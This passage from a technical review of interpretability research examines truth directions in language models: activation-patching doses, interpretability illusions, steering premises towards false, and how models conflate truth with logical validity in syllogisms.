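A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has for the opposite statement. Over this range, a component's contribution to the verdict is nearly linear in the dose, $E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is negative for counterweights. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the effects at the half doses, which is evidence against a backup that suddenly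 switches on. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the models.

Calculating the dose also shows why setting a neuron to zero is a poor way to remove its signal. If its activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one, the midpoint is 4. Setting it to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(5 − 4) = −4 on the true statement, which pushes the activation far past its normal value for a false one. On the false statement the dose is +4, which exaggerates the signal that the statement is false. Replacing the activation with an average over the dataset is better, but the dose still varies from pair to pair. Setting each activation to the midpoint of its own pair is the better way to remove the difference between true and false.

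### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention can also change the answer by a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with interchange interventions. Its smallest example is a network with three units, which hold $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

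We now take a run with input 1 and copy in the value from a run with input 5, but only along the diagonal between the first two units. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the result we would expect if the diagonal direction carried the input to the output, although neither unit does. The first unit differs between the two runs, and copying along the diagonal turns that difference into a change in the second unit.

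Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They searched among the neurons of layer 8 for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Copying values along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, although replacing the activations of all these neurons did not reduce it at all. When they left out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights multiply by zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent. The effect of a direction in the vector that passes from layer to layer changed much less, from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. Values above 100 percent mean that on average the model came to prefer the wrong name.

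In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Leaving out the disconnected part of its direction removed 80 percent of the effect, so the test would class a genuine direction as an illusion. The same calculation removes only 60 percent of the misleading diagonal's effect. But both percentages depend on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' formula requires, both directions keep their full effect. With only one output, the test cannot distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one, with or without rescaling. A layer of GPT-2 Small has 768 outputs, so the objection does not carry over directly to the result about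 names.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measure. The 46.7 percent reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, so they regard the experiment as having found nothing. But the reduction is a real effect. GPT-2 Small normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and the reduction leaves it at roughly 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so a direction may only insert one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on others.

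For truth directions, the risk of an illusion depends on how researchers find the direction. By definition, a dormant direction has about the same value for true and false statements, so it contributes almost nothing to a difference in means. A search optimised to change the answer can still select dormant directions, and Yu and colleagues used this kind of search to find their many directions for "Yes". Most truth experiments also change the vector that passes between layers, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions. But adding too large a multiple of even a difference-in-means direction can activate something that ordinary text would not.

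### Random directions, graded doses and trial-specific signs

A random direction of the same length shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the activation at all. But it is a weak control in a space with thousands of dimensions, because it contains almost none of what separates any two groups of prompts. Ding and Zhang's nonsense direction was a stricter control, and it accounted for a third of their effect. Marks and Tegmark used a similarly strict control, a direction derived from likely and unlikely text.

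Testing pushes of different sizes helps to distinguish a real response from damage to the model. Within the range of natural activations, a real effect should grow with the size of the push and reverse when the push is reversed. In the Gemma model instructed to lie, a push of 0.69 times the typical activation length along the mixed direction raised the share of truthful answers to rivals from 21.1 to 26.4 percent. Doubling the push lowered it to 21.7 percent. Jayabahu did not count this as successful steering. Testing only one of these pushes would have hidden the fact that the effect appeared and then nearly vanished as the push grew.

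A fixed push towards 1 may not change the overall rate if it helps when the bit is 1 and hurts when it is 0. To avoid this cancellation, Jayabahu also used the known bits to push each prompt towards its correct value, and the results were identical. This added little, because the push was the same for prompts with a bit of 1, and for prompts with a bit of 0 the model never answered truthfully whichever direction it was pushed. The control works only if the answers can change in both directions.

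Even with enough room, choosing the sign of the push for each trial would not rule out an answer bias. A push towards the correct bit is also a push towards the correct answer, so the model would become more truthful in either case. Comparing allies with rivals could rule out a bias, because the same bit leads to different answers for the two. If the model computes its answer from the bit, a push towards 1 should make it answer 1 to allies and 0 to rivals, whereas a push that only favours the answer "1" should favour it with both.

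Jayabahu steered only on prompts with rivals. In the Gemma model instructed to lie, moderate pushes towards 1 made "1" the more likely answer. If the model were computing its lie from the altered bit, they should have made "1" less likely. The push may have favoured an answer directly, or come after the model had already turned the truth into a lie.

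## Changing a premise inside the model and measuring the conclusion

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) pushed a model's representation of one statement towards false, then read the truth value of a second statement that the first supports or rules out. The second statement's truth value moved in the right direction in both cases, but by no more than about ten percentage points.

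### The daylight question

Their main prompts come from school science questions. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, with December and June as the options. Below the question, the researchers put two premises, "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and "December is during the winter for New York", and labeled each one correct. The prompt ends with an answer and a verdict on it, such as "December" and "correct".

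The premises support "December" and rule out "June", so the same pair of premises gives one entailed conclusion and one contradicted conclusion. Here, "conclusion" means the final answer, whether or not the premises support it. The entailment is loose because the prompt leaves out the fact that winter days are short.

The researchers denied a premise by calling it "incorrect" instead of inserting "not". "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children, whereas calling the whole sentence incorrect leaves their number open.

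That sentence belongs to a second set of prompts, about pictures that the model is not shown. If "Four children are playing in some water" describes the picture, then "The children are wet" should also be true. Stored knowledge can't establish what is in the picture. However, the wording of these conclusions often reveals whether they were meant to be true, and a probe could detect that.

The probe reads the full stop after the final verdict. It does so once with "correct" and once with "incorrect", and the researchers combine the two readings:

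$$p = \tfrac12\left(1 + p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{incorrect}}\right)$$

If calling "December" correct gets a reading of 0.8 and calling it incorrect gets 0.3, then $p$ is 0.75. If both readings fall by 0.1, $p$ is still 0.75. A uniform bias towards "false" therefore cancels out, which is useful in an inference test.

### Training with and without premises

Schouten and colleagues used difference-in-means, logistic-regression and contrast-consistent probes. They also introduced a more stable variant of the contrast-consistent probe, which looks for a mirror plane that reflects each "correct" activation onto its "incorrect" partner. They trained every probe in two settings, one with no premises in the prompt and one with the premises always affirmed.

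The first setting tests whether a model keeps its own estimate of whether a conclusion is true separate from what the text implies. If it does, a probe trained without premises should detect that estimate, and adding premises should not change the probe's output. But in Llama 2 7B, no layer seemed to yield a probe that was both more accurate than chance and unaffected by the premises.

The directions from the two settings also differed, which agrees with the later finding by Adarsh and colleagues that context turns the truth direction.

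### The premise effect and four errors

Let $p_0$ be the probe's reading for the conclusion alone, $p_+$ the reading after affirmed premises and $p_-$ the reading after denied ones. The premise effect is

$$PE = p_+ - p_0$$

The premise effect should be positive for entailed conclusions and negative for contradicted ones. The researchers also replaced the premises with scrambled text, in which random letters fill each word ($p_s$), and with unrelated sentences ($p_u$). They then defined four errors and measured each in multiples of the premise effect.

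Suppose the readings for "December" are $p_0 = 0.50$, $p_+ = 0.80$, $p_- = 0.56$, $p_s = 0.62$ and $p_u = 0.41$. The premise effect is 0.30, and the errors are:

| Error | What should happen | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Scrambled premises change nothing | $\lvert p_s - p_0\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | 0.12/0.30 = 0.4 |
| E2 | Unrelated premises change nothing | $\lvert p_u - p_0\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | 0.09/0.30 = 0.3 |
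| E3 | Denying a premise does not have the same effect as affirming it | $\max\left((p_- - p_0)/PE,\ 0\right)$ | 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 |
| E4 | Affirming and denying a premise have the same effect | $\lvert p_- - p_+\rvert / \lvert PE\rvert$ | 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 |

E3 applies to a model that accepts whatever the text asserts, whereas E4 applies to a model that relies on its own estimate of the premise. Their sum is always at least 1, because E3 is low only when $p_-$ is near $p_0$, and E4 is low only when $p_-$ is near $p_+$. In the example, the sum is exactly 1.

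E3 can miss the fallacy of denying the antecedent. If the denied premises lowered "December" to 0.05, E3 would be 0, the best possible score, even though a fall that large would suggest that fallacy.

### Relevant premises matter, but so do irrelevant ones

The table gives average readings for the science questions in Llama 2 7B, each at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The last row uses the model's probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect".

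| Probe | Premises in training | Entailed: affirmed / denied | Contradicted: affirmed / denied | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | No | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
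| Mirror plane | No | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Mirror plane | Yes | 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Model's own words | – | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In these prompts the entailed answers are also true, so a high reading for an entailed answer could come from stored knowledge. Comparing affirmed with denied premises avoids this problem because the answers are the same in both conditions. In every row, denying the premises lowers the readings for entailed conclusions and raises those for contradicted ones. This holds even for the probes trained without premises.

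The last two columns are less encouraging, because for probes trained without premises, an irrelevant premise often moves the conclusion about as far as the real one. The results are worse for Llama 2 13B, whose three probes of this kind have E1 scores of about 1.5 to 1.8 at their most accurate layers. By this measure, gibberish moves the conclusion more than the real premise does. Training with premises roughly halves these scores but doesn't bring them near zero.

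The scores make irrelevant premises look somewhat more powerful than they are, because the researchers calculate a ratio for each item and then take an average that leaves out the extremes. Suppose the real premises move one conclusion by 0.40 and another by 0.05, while scrambled text moves both by 0.10. The ratios of the scrambled text's effect to the real premises' effect are 0.25 and 2, so E1 averages about 1.1, even though the real premises moved the conclusions more than twice as far in total. The scores also use absolute values, which hide the direction of each change. Real premises push entailed conclusions up and contradicted ones down, whereas scrambled text may push them in random directions.

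Some of the "unrelated" science premises are related to their questions. The researchers took them from sentences that the dataset's makers had considered but not used. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one of these premises is about clouds and dust blocking light. This overlap could inflate E2, but not E1. Scrambled text could also affect the results, because a model may give less weight to a prompt's next verdict after the prompt has labeled gibberish "correct".

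A better version of these scores would separate random variation from a consistent reaction to irrelevant text. Potash (2026) does this in *Latent Coherence* for probabilities that models state in their answers. He asked some questions in three wordings and estimated the noise from the differences between them. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but most of GLM's inconsistency was noise, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Applying the same correction to E1 and E2 would show whether scrambled premises mislead the model consistently or only add noise to the probe's readings.

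Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models are coherent only to a limited degree, and that calling these readings beliefs would misdescribe the models. The incoherence may come from the probes or from the models. On the science questions with affirmed premises, the best probe in Llama 2 7B was 96 percent accurate, while the model's own answers were 80 percent accurate, so the activations contain information that the answers do not fully reflect.

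### Trusting the text or relying on stored knowledge

A model could respond to the premise "December is during the winter for New York" in two quite different ways. Suppose it gives the premise a probability of 0.9. It gives the answer "December" a probability of 0.95 if the premise is true and 0.2 if it is false. A model that trusts the text should move to 0.95 when the text affirms the premise and to 0.2 when the text denies it. Schouten and colleagues call this a conditional belief. A model that relies on its own estimate should weigh both possibilities,

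$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.875,$$

whatever the text asserts. They call this a marginal belief. Both are reasonable in the right setting. Bao and colleagues make a similar distinction when they note that following a false passage is acceptable if the task is to stay faithful to the passage, but not if the task is to be factually correct.

The second response raises a puzzle about E4, because by the law of total probability, a perfectly coherent model should also assign 0.875 to "December" before it reads any premise. Such a model would show no premise effect, so E4 would require dividing by zero. E4 therefore only makes sense for a model that isn't perfectly coherent, for example because mentioning winter prompts it to use a fact it would otherwise have left out.

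Potash tested whether the stated probabilities of recent models obey this law when the models have to infer the uncertain fact from records in the prompt. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their weighted sums by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Weaker models had larger gaps, especially on claims with several linked parts. If the internal truth values of the strongest models are as coherent as their answers, a large premise effect in one of them would suggest that the model is treating the text's assertions as true. Potash did not examine activations, so this interpretation is a guess.

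On science questions, Llama 2 7B relies mostly on the text. With the difference-in-means probe trained on premises, E3 is 0.04 and E4 is 1.26. When the premises are denied, true answers average 0.52 and false ones 0.49, so the denials remove nearly all the separation between them.

The picture prompts give the opposite result. For the same kind of probe at its most accurate layer, E3 is 0.68 and E4 is 0.35. Calling "Four children are playing in some water" incorrect tends to move "The children are wet" in the same direction as calling it correct. By the definitions above, the model should be relying on its own estimate of the premise, but it has no sound basis for estimating what is in a picture it was never given.

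Two other explanations are more likely. One is association in the sense of Gottlieb and colleagues, since water and wetness go together whether or not the text affirms the premise. The other is that a denied description may be nearly right. If it is incorrect that four children are playing in water, perhaps three are, and they would still be wet.

A near miss could explain why the conclusion remains probable after a denied premise, but not why it would be more probable than after an affirmed one. For difference-in-means probes trained without premises, the entailed picture conclusions averaged 0.65 after denied premises and 0.61 after affirmed ones. In Llama 2 13B, the averages were 0.55 after denied premises and 0.64 after affirmed ones, so the reversal disappeared. To rule out near misses, an experimenter could replace the denial with a description that is incompatible with the conclusion,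 such as one of an empty desert.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make models rely more on the text. Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo 7B with its instruction-tuned version on the science questions. In the tuned model's later layers, errors shifted from E3 towards E4, meaning that whether the text affirmed or denied a premise mattered more. They suggest that tuning teaches a model to represent earlier assertions as true. This is plausible, since users' instructions usually include facts the model is supposed to accept, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one pair of models.

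Who makes the assertion may also matter. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B on general questions. They included "opposite day" prompts, which call for wrong answers, so that the direction would not simply track the expected reply. They then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to claim consciousness or spiritual powers. On questions about those topics, the false answers moved to the true side, while readings for general facts stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect.

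The model's answers changed too. After the conversation about chakras, the supposed energy centres of the body, its accuracy on questions about them fell from 77.8 percent to zero. When the prompt contained an argument between two copies of a model, the truth readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing rather than a change of belief. If they are right, a model that "trusts the text" in the New York prompt may only be representing what is true according to the current speaker.

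### Pushing the premises towards false

All the comparisons so far change the words of the prompt, which changes many things in the activations besides the truth value. Schouten and colleagues therefore also intervened directly on the activations. They gave Llama 2 13B science prompts with affirmed premises and, following the method and settings of Marks and Tegmark, subtracted the truth direction in layers 8 to 14 at the verdict word "correct" and the full stop after it. They took the direction from probes trained with premises, then used the same direction to read the conclusion at the end of the prompt.

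The probability of entailed conclusions fell and that of contradicted conclusions rose. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed conclusions. The difference-in-means and mirror-plane directions had larger effects than the logistic-regression direction. Since every push had the same length, this suggests that the effect depends on the direction and isn't just caused by disturbing the activations.

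Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions "causally mediate" inference, meaning that the text affects the conclusion partly through the premise's position along the direction. The best evidence is that the two kinds of conclusion moved in opposite directions. If the push had simply spread from the premises to later tokens and made everything look false, it would have lowered the entailed and contradicted conclusions alike, or cancelled out in the combined reading. A general preference for the verdict "incorrect" would survive the combination, but it would also lower both. To raise "June" and lower "December", the model must use some information about how each answer relates to the premises.

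This result goes beyond the verdict tests. Several weaknesses remain, and each suggests a condition that a further experiment could add.

The conclusion's truth value comes from a probe, so we don't know whether the push changed what the model would have said. Measuring the answer itself would address this, but Llama 2 13B is a poor model for it, because even denying the premises in the text lowers its stated probability for entailed conclusions only from 0.61 to 0.58. An experimenter should first find a model and a set of prompts where denying the premise in the text clearly changes the answer, and then check whether the push changes it too.

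Using the same direction to push the premise and read the conclusion causes a further problem if that direction does not encode truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites Schouten and colleagues' caution that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In their training prompts with premises, every true answer also fits the premises, so a probe that detects how well a verdict fits its context would score as well as one that detects truth. Pushing a premise along that probe's direction would then make the premise seem out of place, and the model might give it less weight because of that. To separate truth from fit, experimenters could also train the probe on prompts with false premises, where the answer that fits the context is wrong.

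Another weakness is that the push is applied at the word "correct", where the activation encodes both the word and the truth of the statement. If the push made the model treat "correct" as "incorrect", it would have the same effect as editing the text, and we would learn little about truth values. The difference-in-means direction partly protects against this. Its true examples include right answers called "correct" and wrong answers called "incorrect", so the effect of the words should mostly average out. A cleaner test would push at the full stop of a plain premise with no verdict, such as "Tarn is a reptile".

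A change of ten percentage points is small, but it should be compared with the effect of changing the text. In Llama 2 13B, denying the premises in the text lowers the average difference-in-means reading for entailed conclusions by 28 points, from 0.86 to 0.58, at the layer where that probe is most accurate. The push had a little over a third of that effect. However, the researchers pushed at several layers in a row, which can add up to a large displacement. Much of the effect probably comes through other routes, such as information stored at other tokens. Testing pushes of several sizes would help to interpret this result too.

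To measure how much of the effect travels along the direction, experimenters also need to block it. They could deny the premise in the text but use an interchange intervention to restore the value along the direction from a run in which the premise was affirmed. If the whole effect passes through that value, the entailed conclusion should stay at 0.86. If the conclusion only recovers from 0.58 to 0.68, the direction carries

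$$\frac{0.68 - 0.58}{0.86 - 0.58} \approx 0.36$$

of the effect. A push shows that the direction can influence the conclusion, while this test would show how far the model depends on it when it reads ordinary text.

Schouten and colleagues did not report pushing an unrelated premise. This control matters because irrelevant premises in the text already move the conclusions so much. Pushing one towards false should not move "December", or should move it much less than pushing a relevant premise does. The researchers also intervened only on science questions, where the model may have learned both the answer and its association with the premise. With an invented rule, such as the one about reptiles and blue tags, the model would have to work out the conclusion from the prompt. Even then, a probe on the conclusion would measure whether the model represents it as true, not whether the model judges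 the argument valid.

Neither Adarsh and colleagues nor Lampinen and colleagues repeated this intervention in newer models. Adarsh and colleagues found, however, that irrelevant text still affects truth representations. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo 12B, relevant passages usually turned the truth vector further than random words or passages from other items did. In the smaller Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, relevant passages often turned the vector less than irrelevant text did, but usually pushed true and false statements further apart. An experiment that measured only the vector's direction could therefore miss how a small model responds to evidence.

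Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma 3 before it answered and found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They caution that they did not test whether the truth readings they had tracked, which came from the answers, play a causal role. Still, anyone who repeats the premise experiment in a newer model should fit the truth direction at the position and in the kind of text where they will steer. Otherwise, steering meant to make the model treat a premise as false might make it treat the premise as true, and the conclusion would move the wrong way even if the model reasons correctly.

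## Syllogisms: when the truth of a conclusion is taken for the validity of an argument

A model could answer Schouten and colleagues' science questions from memory. Arguments with false conclusions remove this shortcut. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, but a model has to set aside what it knows about whales to judge it correctly.

Such arguments also separate the question of whether to believe that whales walk, which depends on whether the premises are true, from the question of whether the conclusion follows, which does not. If a truth value changes the model's answer to the second question, the model is using irrelevant information.

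Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*). This tendency is usually called the "content effect" or "belief bias". For example, "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil ..." sounds valid because cars do have engines, but something could need oil without having an engine.

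### Four kinds of syllogism

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for content effects in language models and for their cause in the activations. They tested the models on syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories using "all", "some", "no" or "some ... not". Such premises can combine in 64 ways, 27 of which lead to a valid conclusion. The researchers filled in each combination with ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a true conclusion and once with a false one, which gave 1,280 syllogisms. They call a conclusion "plausible" if it is true in the real world.

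The table gives an example of each kind and the accuracy of two models that had to reply "valid" or "invalid" straight away.

| Argument | Conclusion | Example | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid | False | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats | 60.9% | 60.9% |
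| Invalid | True | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid | False | All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines | 98.0% | 97.1% |

Both valid examples are valid only if every category has at least one member. A model that did not assume this would lose accuracy on them whether the conclusion was true or false.

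To measure the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues compare arguments of equal validity. With $A$ for accuracy, the formula is

$$CE = \tfrac12\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right]$$

A score of 0 means that the truth of the conclusion makes no difference to the verdict, and a score of 1 means that the verdict depends on nothing else. For Qwen2.5-32B, the calculation is

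$$\tfrac12\left[(1.000 - 0.609) + (0.980 - 0.675)\right] = \tfrac12(0.391 + 0.305) = 0.348$$

The score for Qwen3-14B is 0.213. Across all ten models, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.418.

Step-by-step reasoning before the answer removes most of the effect, reducing it to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. However, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often have the same bias, with logical-looking steps leading to the believable verdict.

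The models may also have misunderstood the question. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so a model that took "valid" to mean "sound" (valid with true premises) would reject every argument in the second row. That would be a sensible use of truth values, but it would answer the wrong question. Although the prompt explained that "valid" means the conclusion follows, this reading fits Qwen3-14B quite well, since the truth of the conclusion makes a difference of 36 percentage points for valid arguments and only 6 for invalid ones. It cannot explain all of the effect in Qwen2.5-32B, which also accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions, even though invalid arguments are never sound.

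### Truth and validity point in similar directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues next computed two difference-in-means directions at the last token before the answer, one from the syllogisms and one from asking the model whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true or false. They grouped the examples by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, so the first direction separates "valid" from "invalid" answers and the second separates "true" from "false" answers. Adding or subtracting either direction flipped nearly every answer on its own task in late layers and almost none in early layers.

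At the layers where steering worked well, the cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models in the table. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero. As controls, the researchers built directions for two other two-way choices: which of two terms is the broader category, and whether a request is harmful. Their cosines with the validity direction were 0.10 to 0.13 for one control and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

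A cosine of about 0.6 between the truth and validity directions is enough for a push along one to change the verdict on the other. For example, if the average invalid argument has the activation (−2.5, 0) and the average valid one has (2.5, 0), the validity direction is (5, 0). A truth direction of the same length with a cosine of 0.6 is (3, 4). Adding it to the average invalid argument gives (0.5, 4), which is on the valid side. With a cosine of 0.1, the first number would rise only to −2, and the argument would stay on the invalid side.

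The researchers found that in some late layers, pushing along the truth direction flipped most verdicts about validity, and pushing along the validity direction flipped most verdicts about truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where more than three-quarters of the answers flipped. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, about half did.

### A causal effect that makes reasoning worse

A direction can thus strongly affect a model's answers on a reasoning task while making its reasoning worse. Bertolazzi and colleagues always steered the model away from its own answer, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-32B is right about 82 percent of the time, so flipping all its verdicts would leave it right about 18 percent of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein require a truth representation to affect the output the way a belief should, but a belief about whether a conclusion is true should not affect a judgment about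 whether it follows.

After pushing "Tarn is a reptile" towards false, the experimenter should therefore ask whether "Tarn wears a blue tag" follows from the premises, as well as whether it is true. A model that reasons well should become less likely to say that the sentence is true, but its answer about whether the sentence follows should stay the same. If both answers change, the model may be confusing truth with validity, and the change in its answer about truth is weaker evidence that it reasons with the premise.

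The natural differences between models also fit the idea that truth interferes with validity. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was 0.056 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity between the two directions. Asking for an immediate answer instead of step-by-step reasoning raised the content effect by 0.188. However, the 57 combinations come from only ten models, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.056 estimate runs from 0.01 to 0.10.

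### Do the directions mark truth or only the reply?

Both tasks end with a choice between two answers, and both directions come from the token just before the answer. The directions may therefore represent only the answer the model is about to give, the same answer bias that could explain the verdict tests. It fits this explanation that the directions work only in late layers and at the last token, whereas Marks and Tegmark steered in early layers at the end of a statement.

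The two controls show that not every two-way choice produces the similarity. But a model that answers "valid" or "true" is endorsing something the prompt asserts, and neither control task asks for an endorsement. A better control would ask for one unrelated to truth, such as whether a sentence is spelled correctly. Another would assign the letters A and B to the answers at random, as Jayabahu did in the game with the secret bit, so that no particular word goes with "valid".

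A second problem is that step-by-step reasoning greatly reduces the content effect but does not significantly change the similarity of the truth and validity directions across the ten models (p = 0.625). Steering along the truth direction also still flips validity verdicts. Similar directions at the last token are therefore not enough to produce the bias. One likely reason is that the model's written steps have already settled the verdict by then, so measurements at that token capture only how the model represents its reply. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only the last token and suggest following both representations through the whole written answer.

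They also guess that the bias arises because most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so validity and truth usually occur together in the training data. This resembles the co-occurrence hypothesis of Ravfogel and colleagues, and experimenters could test it in the same way, by training small models on text and varying how often the valid arguments have false premises.

### Correcting the bias

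To reduce the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on the truth task from the average activation on the validity task. They added 1.5 times this difference to the activations of Qwen2.5-32B at layer 43. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.2 percent.

These figures show how the correction affected each kind of argument. Accuracy here is the average over the four groups in the first table, so adding half the content effect gives the accuracy where truth and validity agree, and subtracting the same amount gives the accuracy where they conflict.

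| Qwen2.5-32B | Truth and validity agree | Truth and validity conflict | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 99% | 64% | 0.348 |
| Immediate answer with the correction | 86% | 79% | 0.072 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 99% | 90% | 0.096 |

The correction spreads the errors more evenly without making the model much better at logic. It raises accuracy by about 14 points on the hard arguments and lowers it by about 13 on the easy ones. Step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy by 26 points on the hard arguments without lowering it on the easy ones. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers report that the correction raised accuracy from 86.5 to 96.7 percent, but they give the same 96.7 percent for step-by-step reasoning, so one of these figures may be a copying error. They also chose the layer based on how well the correction worked there, so the correction's results are best-case.

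It is unclear why this correction works. If the later layers only took a weighted sum of the activation, adding the same vector to every argument would shift every score equally. The model would answer "valid" more or less often, but the truth of the conclusion would affect the score as much as before. The later layers must therefore respond nonlinearly to the added vector. The vector also includes everything else that differs between the two tasks, such as the presence of premises and the answer words. The correction's success is therefore weak evidence that it separates truth from validity.

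Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried another correction. They took the average activation on arguments that a model judged correctly, subtracted the average on arguments it judged wrongly, and steered along the difference. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering one way improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering the opposite way improved it on invalid ones. Steering that only made the answer "valid" more or less likely would have the same effect. If the direction represented good reasoning, adding it should improve accuracy on every kind of argument. Llama 3.2 1B did best when the researchers subtracted the direction that was meant to lead to correct answers, with accuracy rising from 58 to 74 percent.

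They then used a classifier to choose whether to push the model towards answering "valid" or "invalid". For each new argument, the classifier finds the training arguments with the most similar activations and picks the label that most of them have. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8 to 92.6 percent. The activations evidently contain information about validity that the model's answers do not fully reflect. But the researchers' classifier extracted this information using labelled examples, so the gain does not show that the model reasoned better.

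A direction for good reasoning should also help on other reasoning tasks. The fixed push that worked best on syllogisms had mixed effects on two other benchmarks. Llama 3.2 1B gained 4 points on one and lost 1.6 on the other, while Gemma 2 9B lost 10 and 6.4 points.

Valentino and colleagues' figures for the content effect are not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Valentino and colleagues average two differences in accuracy, one between arguments with plausible and implausible content and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. Suppose one model always answers "valid" and another answers "valid" exactly when the conclusion is true. If the sign of each difference is ignored, both models score 50 out of 100, although only the second responds to content. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives the first model 0 and the second 1. On Valentino and colleagues'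 measure, a push that only balances "valid" and "invalid" answers can therefore look like a reduction in content effects. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a syllogism competition in which a similar measure lowers a system's final score.

### Impossible and invented premises

Syllogisms are only one form of argument. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (first released as "If Pigs Could Fly"), Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on nine logical forms and five existing sets of reasoning problems. They put the false premises in the prompt, rather than training them into the models, and told the models to reason only from the prompt. Accuracy averaged 72 percent when the content agreed with what models know and 58 percent when it conflicted.

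The gap depended on the form of the argument. It was small for "if A then B; A; so B" but over 30 points for "A or B; not A; so B". Longer chains of reasoning hardly widened it. If models lost track of long arguments, the gap should have grown with length, so the conflict with stored knowledge is a better explanation.

Joishy and colleagues roughly halved the gap, to 7 points, by asking the model whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed. Overall accuracy rose by 4 points. The benefit disappeared when they put both questions into one prompt. They think the separate first step helps the model keep its knowledge apart from the rules of the task. That fits the evidence that models confuse truth with validity, but the extra exchange also changes the prompt in other ways, and they did not measure activations.

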